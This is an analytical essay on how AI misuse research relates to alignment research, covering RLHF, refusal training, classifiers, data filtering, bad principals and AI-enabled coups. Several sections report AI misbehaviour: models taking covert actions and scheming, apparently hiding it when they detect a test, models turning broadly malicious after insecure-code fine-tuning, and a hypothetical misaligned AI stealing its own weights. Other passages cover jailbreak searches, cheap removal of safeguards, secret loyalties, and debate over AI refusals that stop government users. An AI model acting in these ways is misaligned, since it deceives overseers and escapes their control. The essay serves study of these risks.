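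Amodei's October reply also complicates the idea that self-interest would be enough. Mowshowitz quotes him listing the strong biological safeguards among measures that had been "very costly to us commercially". If that is right, Anthropic adopted them partly against its commercial interest, and a less scrupulous competitor could save money by leaving them out. Alignment researchers who relied on incentives in 2020 were right that companies would work on misuse, but some of that work has depended on people inside the companies who were willing to accept the commercial cost.

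## Whether misuse needs different techniques

A company that pays to prevent misuse could still give the job to a separate team, which would be sensible if misuse and misalignment need different tools. Alignment researchers could have believed in 2020 that they do, but they had little to test this on because almost nobody had built a defence against misuse into a model. Developers have since built several. Some come directly from alignment research, and others resemble the work of a bank's fraud department.

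### Training GPT-2 on people's preferences

The most important shared tool is preference training, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Researchers usually call it reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano, Amodei, Leike and others had used it in 2017 in simple simulated environments, and two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied it to GPT-2. One of their tasks was to make the model continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. It worked like this:

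1. GPT-2 writes four continuations of a passage, and a paid labeller picks the best one.
2. A reward model learns to predict the labellers' choices by giving each continuation a score.
3. GPT-2 writes about two million more continuations. The reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts GPT-2 towards the kind that score well.

If r(x, y) is the score for continuation y of passage x, the reward model's estimate of the chance that a labeller picks continuation b is

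P(b) = e^r(x, y_b) / [e^r(x, y_0) + e^r(x, y_1) + e^r(x, y_2) + e^r(x, y_3)]

Suppose the four continuations score 2, 1, 0 and 0. The formula gives the first a 61% chance, the second 22%, and the others 8% each. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns a high probability to the choices labellers made.

GPT-2 could exploit this by finding strange text that happens to score well. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

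R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here ρ is the original GPT-2 and π is the version in training. A text loses points if π is much more likely than ρ to produce it, and β sets the size of this penalty. In a test without the penalty, the model produced positive-sounding nonsense such as "easily easily easily".

With 5,000 human choices, the method produced a model whose continuations labellers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time. The researchers wanted the method partly for safety, because proposals such as amplification need people and models to communicate in ordinary language. They were preparing for the kinds of designs that Hubinger compared the following year.

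However, their instructions also told labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, no matter how cheerful it was. This is a developer's rule about what a model should not write, and GPT-2 learned it the same way it learned to be cheerful.

A programming error then reversed the rule. Someone tidying the code flipped the sign of the reward, so training pushed GPT-2 towards whatever labellers liked least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the text stayed fluent. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller stop a run that was going wrong, as Toyota lets its workers stop the assembly line.

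This was an accident, but a malicious developer could flip the sign on purpose. Preference training makes a model do more of whatever its trainers reward, whether that is cheerfulness, obscenity or refusing to help a swindler. By 2019, alignment researchers already had a method they could have applied to misuse. Miles Brundage, lead author on the 2018 report on malicious use, commented on their paper and could have suggested this application.

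### From summaries to refusals

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues used the method to train models whose summaries people preferred to those of much larger models that had only learned to imitate human summaries. In 2021 *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, brought misuse into the definition of alignment by calling an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A harmless AI politely refuses to help somebody build a bomb, and ideally recognises such a request when the user disguises it. Christiano's 2018 definition had treated recognising a disguised request as a matter of competence.

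Askell and colleagues saw that an assistant cannot always be both helpful to its user and harmless to everyone else. They also thought that ideas of harm vary between people and cultures, and that whoever deploys a model must take responsibility for how they define alignment. On this view, the user's wishes do not automatically take priority, though it remains open whose wishes should count.

The author list also brings together people who had worked on misuse and people who had worked on alignment, two groups that hardly published together at OpenAI in 2019. It includes Jack Clark, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, and Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, who had both helped write the preference-training paper.

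One of their experiments suggests that alignment work can reduce misuse even when that isn't its aim. They gave their models a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. The assistant never refused a dangerous request or resisted manipulation in these conversations, yet models given the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour. They seem to have inferred how such an assistant generally behaves and applied this to requests the examples didn't cover. This would help against casual misuse, but it is poor protection against a determined user.

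Developers now usually train models to refuse harmful requests, and Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of data for this. One is examples of good refusals for the model to imitate, and the other is pairs of answers to a harmful request, with the harmless one labelled as better. The second kind is essentially what the labellers of 2019 produced, except that the labels now concern topics such as bombs and fraud instead of happy endings.

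It is unclear how deep the training goes. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers worried that their techniques might make models aligned only "on the surface". Later work cited by Shah and colleagues partly supports this. Most of the effect of such training seems to come from changing the first few words of a reply, and the dangerous knowledge stays in the model.

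Refusal training also makes a model either answer or decline, which suits a request for bomb instructions better than a question about how advance-payment fraud works. A scammer or his target could ask that question. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method that instead rewards a model for the safety of what it writes. The model can then explain how the fraud works without writing the scam letters.

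To compare the newer method with refusal training, the researchers trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. The version trained with the newer method was both safer and more helpful. OpenAI had used refusal training for o3 and switched to the newer method for GPT-5 Thinking.

### Letting the model read the rules

Labellers in preference training may follow written rules, but the model sees only their choices and has to infer the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching the text of the company's safety policies to its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

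Developers first train a model to be helpful, without any safety data. They then give it requests along with the relevant policy, and it produces reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. They delete the policy from these examples and train the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the policy without seeing it. Finally, a reward model with access to the policies scores further answers. People do not have to write or label the answers.

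OpenAI called this an alignment strategy, but tested it mainly on misuse. In its main example, a user disguises a request for advice on taking payments that the police cannot trace. The model o1 works out what the user is asking for, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and models from Anthropic and Google, and was less likely to refuse harmless requests.

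Nine months later, OpenAI used the same method against scheming, a classic alignment problem in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) measured scheming by counting covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The models learned rules against deception, including a duty to report violations, instead of a policy on illegal advice.

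| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The covert actions fell about thirtyfold across more than 180 test environments that the models had not trained on. This is good evidence that one method can serve both purposes. But the improvement was much smaller in the third row, which comes from a different kind of test that used conversations closer to ordinary use.

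The models may have recognised that they were being tested. They mentioned this more often after the training, and a model schemed more when researchers removed such thoughts from its reasoning. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a summary by Apollo Research, OpenAI's partner in the study, also states that the training reduced scheming but did not eliminate it.

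The same training is therefore harder to check when the target is scheming. Developers can check whether a model still falls for jailbreaks by trying more of them and seeing how many work. But a model that stops scheming in tests may only have learned to hide it better, and the test results would look the same either way. Researchers need some way to study why the model acts as it does, such as reading its reasoning, which works only as long as the written reasoning reflects the model's actual reasons.

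### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Misuse and misalignment might also be connected inside a model, so that changing one changes the other. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, came across such a connection while training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. In each task, a user asked for ordinary help and the answer contained code with an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

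The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reported that it gave misaligned answers to a set of selected questions 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Its answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and advice to a user fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

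This effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same code but had the user ask for security flaws, for example to teach a class, so the bad code alone did not cause it. In the original examples, the assistant was harming someone who trusted it. The researchers think the model learned from the assistant's apparent intent and generalized far beyond programming.

Somebody who trains a model to do one harmful job might get a model that behaves badly in general. Misuse can therefore produce misalignment, which gives a developer who worries about either problem a reason to care about the other. Malicious customers also become harder to catch, because a company that lets customers fine-tune its model may look for obviously harmful training data, but the model can learn harmful behaviour that the data doesn't cover.

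Another comparison in the same research supports treating misuse and misalignment as separate problems. A model trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but it did not show the same broad misalignment as the models trained on insecure code. Those models usually still refused openly harmful requests, yet gave malicious answers to innocent ones, such as recommending a hitman. A company that tested only for refusals would have approved them.

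This is the clearest experimental sign that willingness to help bad people and a tendency to behave badly are separate traits. How much they matter in practice is less clear, because another AI model judged the answers, and Betley and colleagues warned that their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in real use. Even if the traits are separate, they may not need separate remedies. Other researchers greatly reduced the misalignment with a little further training on harmless examples, which is an ordinary way to shape a model's behaviour.

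### An opponent who keeps trying

The techniques differ more when somebody is trying to defeat them. Ziegler and colleagues had an ordinary training failure when they trained GPT-2 to summarise articles. It learned to copy whole sentences, probably in part because labellers could quickly check that a copied sentence was accurate. Nobody wanted this failure or tried to trigger it, and it mattered roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in normal use.

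An average failure rate that would be excellent for accidents can be useless against misuse, because attackers deliberately search for failures. Suppose a model wrongly complies with one disguised request in a thousand. An honest customer may never see this happen, but an attacker who tries 1,000 different disguises, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. He can then reuse it and share it with others.

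The standard response is to search for inputs that defeat the model, train it to handle them, and repeat. Shah and colleagues doubt that this can ever make a model fully robust. Despite more than 9,000 papers on the equivalent problem in image recognition, image classifiers are still easy to fool for anyone with full access to them. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend further defences that do not depend on the model's judgement.

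A scheming model would be an opponent too, but developers have different powers over it than over human attackers. They can inspect the model's internal workings, change its training or switch it off, whereas with human attackers they can close their accounts, ask for their passports or report them to the police.

### Screening the conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic built classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers write plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block, and a model uses the rules to generate a large set of examples. The researchers then train one classifier on these examples to read the user's request and another to read the reply as it appears and cut it off if necessary.

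Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets past the safeguards on most of a set of forbidden questions. To count as a success, an answer had to cover enough of the points in a full answer. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts against an early version of the safeguards, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got about as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

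That version blocked too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built another. In automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the new classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The new classifiers raised refusals in real use by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. The evidence is good, but the 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the earlier version, and the small increase in refusals was measured on the new one.

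The computing required has since fallen. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a lightweight first check on every exchange and sent only suspicious ones to a more computationally demanding classifier. The system needed about a fortieth of the computing of their baseline classifier and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. It includes a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity. Probes are also a standard tool for studying whether a model is being deceptive.

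Misuse research and alignment research also involve some of the same people. Jan Leike, the first author of the 2018 reward-modelling agenda, gave Cunningham and colleagues high-level guidance. Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 wanted policy institutions to work on misuse, gave feedback on their paper.

### Watching the customer

A classifier that sees one conversation at a time cannot stop a poisoner who asks about one chemical today and another next week. To catch the poisoner, a developer has to compare a user's requests over time, and perhaps across several accounts. Shah and colleagues took the idea partly from banks. American banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so criminals split large sums into smaller ones, and lawmakers made this splitting a crime. A developer could similarly penalise customers for trying to evade its monitoring.

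Another proposal is to limit who can use a model's dangerous abilities. A company could ask for identification, check lists of known terrorists, or require a written description of the work, as universities do for potentially dangerous research. A vaccine researcher might then use a version of the model that discusses viruses in detail, while everyone else uses a weaker one. OpenAI's reviews of GPT-3 customers were an early, simpler form of this. In April 2025, most of the more elaborate checks were still proposals.

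Such measures draw little on alignment research. They also reduce users' privacy and make honest researchers wait for approval, which preference training does not. If misuse could be stopped only by such measures, alignment researchers would have had a good reason to leave it to others.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

None of these safeguards works once a developer publishes a model's weights, the problem OpenAI faced with GPT-2. One possible answer is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

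*Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. The study then attacked the models by training them on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that had been removed. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after the main training, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool.

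Filtering may work less well for skills than for facts. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Filtering probably had a limited effect because much of hacking is ordinary programming, which no company wants to remove from its model. The weights became public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), so whatever ability remained is now available to anyone who can run the model.

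Data filtering has been proposed for alignment as well as for preventing misuse. Removing virology from the training data seems to help only against misuse, because ignorance of viruses doesn't improve a model's goals. But STEM AI, one of the designs that Hubinger reviewed in 2020, depended on the same idea. Alignment researchers considered removing knowledge of human psychology before anyone tested removing biology at this scale.

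### Christiano's objection

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT launched, Christiano published *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications*. By then many people knew alignment methods only as the reason a chatbot refused their requests. He feared that a backlash from frustrated users might lead people to dismiss the danger he cared about most, an AI that kills everyone.

He defined alignment here as getting an AI to try to do what its designer wants, which identified the operator as the developer more clearly than he had in 2018. He gave a chatbot that helps users break the law against its developer's wishes as an example of misalignment in existing systems. He welcomed such failures as a way to test alignment methods. But he thought deciding what a chatbot should refuse was a job for developers, customers and lawmakers, and that as an alignment researcher he had no stake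 in it.

Christiano's objection therefore concerned priorities and reputation, not whether misuse needs different techniques. His examples suggest that it does not, and that training a model to respect its developer's limits is alignment work. The objection is reasonable in some cases, since a company might present a chatbot that never swears as proof that it has made AI safe. It applies less well to refusing to help a bomb maker, because few people object to that refusal and the consequences of helping could be enormous.

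Casper accepted the point about a backlash but rejected the general idea that work on existential safety is separate from near-term applications. Christiano replied that he agreed with most of what Casper had written. He thought some near-term uses of alignment could plausibly be top priorities, and that researchers should help people with such uses and learn from their difficulties. He still wanted to be clear about his own aim, partly because clear goals lead to better research and partly because he might otherwise mislead people about what he was working on. By the end, the two differed mostly in emphasis.

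### Two kinds of adversary

Google DeepMind's 2025 agenda takes on both problems and sorts them by who has bad intentions. In misuse the adversary is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI. Shah and colleagues chose this division because they thought that bad people and bad AI systems call for very different defences. Set side by side, many of these turn out to be similar tools with different targets:

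| Tool | Against misuse | Against misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model to refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks | Use AI to help people judge the model's work, then train on those judgements |
| Monitoring | Look for users who seek dangerous abilities | Look for harmful actions by the model itself |
| Access limits | Restrict who can use the model | Restrict what the model can reach, as for an untrusted employee |
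| Attack tests | Testers play a malicious user | Testers make the model itself malicious and see whether the safeguards hold |

The largest difference is in training. Most people can see that instructions for a bomb are harmful, so training a model to refuse such requests needs little new theory about how to judge an answer. But a very capable model may produce work whose flaws its human overseers cannot see. Shah and colleagues' plan has to solve this problem for misalignment, but not for misuse. They suggest, for example, that two copies of the model could point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge.

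The other rows have more in common. The tests with a malicious model explicitly extend the tests with a malicious user. A monitor that takes little compute and passes difficult cases to a more capable one can be used on either customers or models. Researchers who build such a monitor for one purpose can reuse much of it for the other, so the difference in defences is a reason for some specialisation but a weak reason for two separate fields.

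Misuse especially needs policy experts because an attacker whom one company turns away can go to another with weaker safeguards. Shah and colleagues therefore think all leading developers need to adopt safeguards, which no technique inside a single laboratory can achieve.

They also warned that their risk areas overlap. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a malicious person to help it steal its own weights. For such cases they proposed using the defences against misuse and misalignment together, and left to future research whether these combinations need defences of their own.

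## Whether an obedient AI makes misuse worse

All of these defences depend on a developer who wants to use them. The training that makes a model refuse a swindler can also make it serve whoever controls the training. The most serious objection to leaving misuse out of alignment research is therefore that the research could increase misuse if it succeeds, because an AI that reliably does what its operator wants will do so for a bad operator too. A criminal may tolerate more errors than a hospital does, but he still gains from a tool that makes fewer.

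*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes how, before GPT-4's release, OpenAI first used preference training to make the model as helpful as possible to users, and only afterwards trained it to be harmless. A tester with access to the early version pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow AI down. The model suggested assassinating leaders in the field, and gave names and reasons. That version was closely aligned with its user, though nobody has suggested that OpenAI meant to release it.

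### Bad principals

Guest and colleagues, advising governments and foundations that might fund alignment research, warned of a "bad principal problem". In economics, a principal is someone who delegates work to another. If the principal wants to do harm, better alignment makes the AI both more useful for the harm and less risky for the principal to use. A dictator might hesitate to hand mass surveillance to a system that could fail badly or turn on him, and alignment research would remove that reason to hesitate.

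Guest and colleagues defined alignment by what the developer intends, so the problem arises when the developer is the wrongdoer, or when a wrongdoer gets hold of the weights and becomes the new principal. It does not arise when a user wants to misuse a system and its developer objects. A wrongdoer who has the weights can take over a model cheaply. In research they cited, a few hundred dollars and consumer-grade computers were enough to remove most of a language model's safety features.

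They also described a "dangerous valley", in which partial success at alignment could do more harm than failure. It affects both accidents and misuse. A developer will not release a system that is very likely to cause a catastrophe, because the developer would suffer too. As alignment improves, release may become worth the risk for the developer but not for everyone else, since the developer collects much of the profit and bears only part of the damage.

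Guest and colleagues listed four ways alignment work might backfire, roughly in order of expected harm, and put the bad principal problem last, though they did not try to rank the four rigorously. They were confident that funders could deal with all four and that alignment research was very valuable overall. They suggested countering bad principals with licences for developing powerful AI, control over large computing clusters, better protection of model weights, and criminal penalties. These measures limit who has an obedient AI without making it less obedient.

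### Ted, Mark and everyone else

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) treated the same difficulty as an economic question. They called an AI directly aligned if its goals are consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on other people, and socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

In one of their examples, Ted builds software to screen job applicants. He leaves out race to avoid racial bias, but the software picks it up from names and addresses and makes biased choices. This is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted did not want the bias. In another, Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network to keep people there longer. He finds out that it is making politics much more polarised, and he carries on. The system is doing what Mark wants, so only social alignment has failed.

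Korinek and Balwit also considered a version in which Mark is dismayed by the polarisation. The software and its effects are the same, but now direct alignment has failed too. Whether a system is directly aligned therefore depends partly on how much its operator cares about other people. Research that makes software follow Mark's wishes more closely would help him if he is dismayed by the polarisation, but would not reduce it if he is indifferent.

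They thought Christiano's 2018 definition was largely about direct alignment, because the AI's operator might want something that does great harm to other people. Economists call such harm an externality when the people harmed neither agreed to it nor were compensated.

Social alignment is harder to define, because people disagree. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no general method of combining individual preferences, short of letting one person decide everything, always produces a consistent ranking of society's options. Korinek and Balwit therefore asked only that a socially aligned AI respect the choices on which nearly everyone agrees. Society has to settle its other disagreements through politics and law. This is enough to condemn the swindler, since hardly anyone favours fraud, but it gives much less guidance about a weapon that some citizens think their country needs and others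 want to ban.

Society can impose rules on an AI's operator or on the AI itself. Rules for operators are enough if operators obey the law and AI systems obey operators. When an operator breaks the law, a rule built into the AI may partly compensate for the operator's failure to comply. Training a model to refuse to help with fraud is one way to build in such a rule.

### One bad request in a thousand

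A small model with invented numbers shows when training for obedience does more harm than good. Suppose a company trains its AI to follow users' wishes more reliably. The expected harm per request is

H = m·c·Lm + (1 − m)·f·La

Here m is the share of requests that are malicious, c is the chance that a malicious request succeeds, and f is the chance that an honest request ends in a harmful failure. Lm is the average loss when a malicious request succeeds, and La is the average loss from a failure on an honest one.

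Suppose one request in 1,000 is malicious (m = 0.001) and an ordinary failure causes a loss of 1. Training cuts the failure rate on ordinary requests, f, from 0.02 to 0.005, but it also raises the chance that a malicious request succeeds, c, from 0.3 to 0.9. The drop in failures reduces the expected loss per request by 0.999 × 0.015, or about 0.015. The extra misuse increases it by 0.001 × 0.6 × Lm, or 0.0006 × Lm, where Lm is the loss from one successful misuse. Training therefore increases the total expected loss if Lm is more than about 25.

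The table gives the harm per 1,000 requests for three values of Lm:

| Version of the AI | Lm = 10 | Lm = 100 | Lm = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 23 | 50 | 320 |
| After the training, with no refusals | 14 | 95 | 905 |
| After the training, refusing 80% of malicious requests | 7 | 23 | 185 |

Obedience training alone reduces total harm if a successful crime is ten times as bad as an ordinary failure, but increases it if the crime is 100 times as bad. If the AI also refuses 80% of malicious requests, c falls to 0.18, which is lower than before the training, so total harm falls no matter how large Lm is. The same is true whenever refusals stop more than two thirds of malicious requests. If they stop only half, the training increases total harm only when Lm is above about 100, compared with about 25 without refusals.

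Wrongly refusing honest people also does harm. If the AI refuses 1% of honest requests, and each refusal does a fifth as much harm as an ordinary failure, the refusals do as much harm as about 2 ordinary failures per 1,000 requests. The training still prevents about 15 failures per 1,000 requests.

The model makes misuse look easier to stop than it is. In the model, an attacker asks only once, but a determined one would keep disguising the request in new ways. The model also keeps m fixed, although an AI that reliably helps criminals would probably attract more of them. On the other hand, Lm should count only the harm that an attacker could not have done with some other tool, which may be much less than the total.

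Because La is an average, it also obscures the danger that alignment researchers fear most, an AI takeover. Suppose one failure in a million is a disaster that causes a loss of 10 million instead of 1. La then rises to about 11, and the break-even value of Lm rises to about 275. Two people who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about whether obedience is worth having if one of them takes an AI takeover more seriously.

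### How much obedience a wrongdoer needs

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) applied the objection to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they meant AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work. A misaligned AGI may take power for itself, but if the AGI is aligned, the people it obeys may use it to dominate everyone else. The philosopher Simon Friederich had argued that the second danger follows from the meaning of alignment, because a completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want.

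Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung replied that this depends on whose goals the AGI shares. If it shares the goals of everyone whose interests matter morally, it would not ignore any of their interests. But alignment techniques work for any goals, so somebody with enough access can take a model aligned with everyone and retrain it to serve one person. Anthropic researchers had acknowledged that one of their training methods would make it easier to train harmful systems. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concluded that there is probably a trade-off in practice, even though the definition of alignment does not require one.

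The size of the trade-off may depend on whether alignment is static or dynamic. A statically aligned AI has goals that match people's current goals, while a dynamically aligned AI keeps matching them as they change. For example, an AI with the fixed goal of running a hospital well would be a poor tool for an owner who later decides to start a war, but an AI that always adopts its owner's latest goal would help with both. A long criminal plan needs dynamic alignment. But a statically aligned AI becomes misaligned as soon as its owners have a good reason to change their minds, so using static alignment to make misuse harder also makes accidents more likely.

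Some research may avoid the trade-off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung thought work on robustness to unfamiliar or hostile inputs could make jailbreaks harder without giving anyone a new way to redirect the system. They were more worried about training for helpfulness and honesty, because a helpful, honest AI is more useful to someone who wants to misuse it. They recognised that training for harmlessness makes misuse harder, but doubted it was reliable enough.

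Their conclusion is speculative, as they acknowledged, because nobody can test it on an AGI. It is also more plausible for some wrongdoers than for others. Developers already use preference training to make models refuse to help criminals, so a criminal who cannot retrain the model may be worse off because of alignment research, while one who controls the training is better off.

### Coups without soldiers

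Refusals do not stop people who can decide what the model refuses. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined an extreme case, in which a small group or even one person uses advanced AI to seize control of a country. They thought this could happen even in an established democracy, in three ways:

- A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him.
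- The leader of an AI project secretly builds in a loyalty to himself, so that military robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup.
- A few officials or executives keep for themselves an AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

A coup has so far needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse to shoot or might warn somebody. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked whether authoritarian governments could use Christiano's techniques. Christiano said that even a very authoritarian ruler depends on a great many people, which gives them some power over him. If AI systems did those people's work, one person could give all the orders.

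Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wanted developers to adopt rules against helping with coups and apply them to their own leaders, to check models for secret loyalties, and to share their strongest systems with several parties. They also wanted governments to buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier. Some of these measures are institutional, but finding a secret loyalty is a technical problem that alignment researchers already know well. A secretly loyal model behaves well in testing and serves another goal later, like the deceptive model Hubinger feared, and differs mainly in that somebody gave it that goal deliberately.

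A coup of this kind could also end in an accident. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems with great power when few people could check those systems. If the systems were misaligned, they might keep the power. Making such coups harder therefore also makes an AI takeover less likely.

These scenarios cannot yet be tested against real cases, and they assume AI that could replace most of an army or a civil service. They are most useful for showing which protections would disappear. For example, human soldiers can refuse unlawful orders. Nobody had to design that safeguard, but developers would have to build a similar one into the machines that replaced soldiers.

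### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In a 2026 dispute with the US government, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company thought AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and considered mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. In March, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain under two laws. Anthropic sued over both designations, and two courts reached different conclusions.

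In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of them. She found that it was not based on a credible threat and was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government's negotiating position, as reported in Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on using Anthropic's products.

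On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's views on regulating AI. He relied partly on the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation overseas, which left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. Reuters quoted the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and making important operations fail.

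The two sides disagreed about who should be Claude's operator, the H in Christiano's definition. A model that refuses to help with mass surveillance is behaving as it should if the operator is the developer, but is at fault if the operator is the military user. The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could treat the possibility of such refusals as a national security risk. The ruling was about whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier, so it does not settle whether the uses Anthropic had barred would be wrong.

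The case is fairly good evidence that limits trained into a model can restrain a powerful user, since the Pentagon made an effort to oppose them. It is also evidence that this restraint is weak, because a government that dislikes one company's limits can buy from another. Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, so other developers may conclude that a more obedient model is easier to sell.

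On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

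### Why build obedient AI anyway

Christiano accepted much of the objection when Patel put it to him. He said AI technology includes both a system's abilities and its willingness to do what people want. Improving that willingness reduces the risk of a takeover, but it also helps the technology work and so contributes to its other harms. Without alignment research, he said, society would have a bigger "buffer" against malicious uses, because people would have less use for unreliable AI.

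He thought this was one of the most harmful ways to keep a buffer. Society could instead limit computing power or the building of powerful models, which would hold back malicious users without leaving the AI that does exist out of control. An unreliable AI serves doctors and engineers poorly as well as criminals. He judged that alignment work would significantly reduce the risk of a takeover before it sped up AI by as much as a year. He gave no calculation for this, and he granted that someone worried enough about the other dangers could conclude the opposite.

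This is a convincing defence of alignment research, but a weaker defence of leaving misuse to others. If alignment research makes AI more useful to malicious people, the researchers have a reason to work on misuse too.

Another possible answer is to build AI that resists bad operators. But an AI that overrules people whenever it judges them to be doing wrong will sometimes judge badly, and nobody may be able to stop it. Many alignment researchers therefore want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it or change its goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung pointed out that a corrigible AI is also easier to misuse. An AGI that could prevent a thief from retraining it could probably also prevent its developers from fixing a mistake in its goals.

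An AI could instead refuse to help and do nothing more. Such an AI would refuse to build the surveillance system, but it would not sabotage one that people built themselves, and it would let its developers retrain it. This keeps most of the benefit of corrigibility, because people lose only the AI's help if it refuses by mistake. But it offers little protection against a bad developer, who can train the refusal away.

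Laws and institutions can restrain operators when the AI does not. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argued that many such measures reduce both accidents and misuse, unlike some technical work. Their examples were slowing the race between developers, having outsiders assess systems before release, making companies liable for harm, and checking customers' identities. They considered publishing a model's weights a harder case, because it lets more people misuse the model but also prevents a few from having all the power.

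These restraints work well against an ordinary company. If the owner of a freelance marketplace told its cover-letter tool to invent qualifications, clients could sue and prosecutors could bring charges, even if the tool obeyed. The restraints work much less well against a government that controls the police and ignores the courts, or against a ruler who no longer needs human soldiers. Any refusals that developers had trained into the AI might then be among the few obstacles left, but only while the ruler could neither retrain the system nor get another.

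## Harms that fit no single category

If alignment researchers, security staff and regulators each take one category of risk, nobody may address a harm that belongs to several categories or to none. Security staff may consider it an alignment problem, alignment researchers may leave it to regulators, and regulators may wait for engineers to fix it. How much this matters depends on how common such harms are and whether any have been neglected.

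### Bob buys a business adviser

*Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) imagines a businessman called Bob who can buy an AI system that plans business strategy. His company will thrive if he buys it and struggle if he doesn't. He suspects that if people keep buying such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as firms run petrol vehicles even when their owners expect climate change to be a catastrophe. The systems slowly accumulate resources, and their only goal turns out to be for certain businesses to succeed on paper. They eventually use the universe's resources to create many thriving 21st-century companies, which leaves the future worthless.

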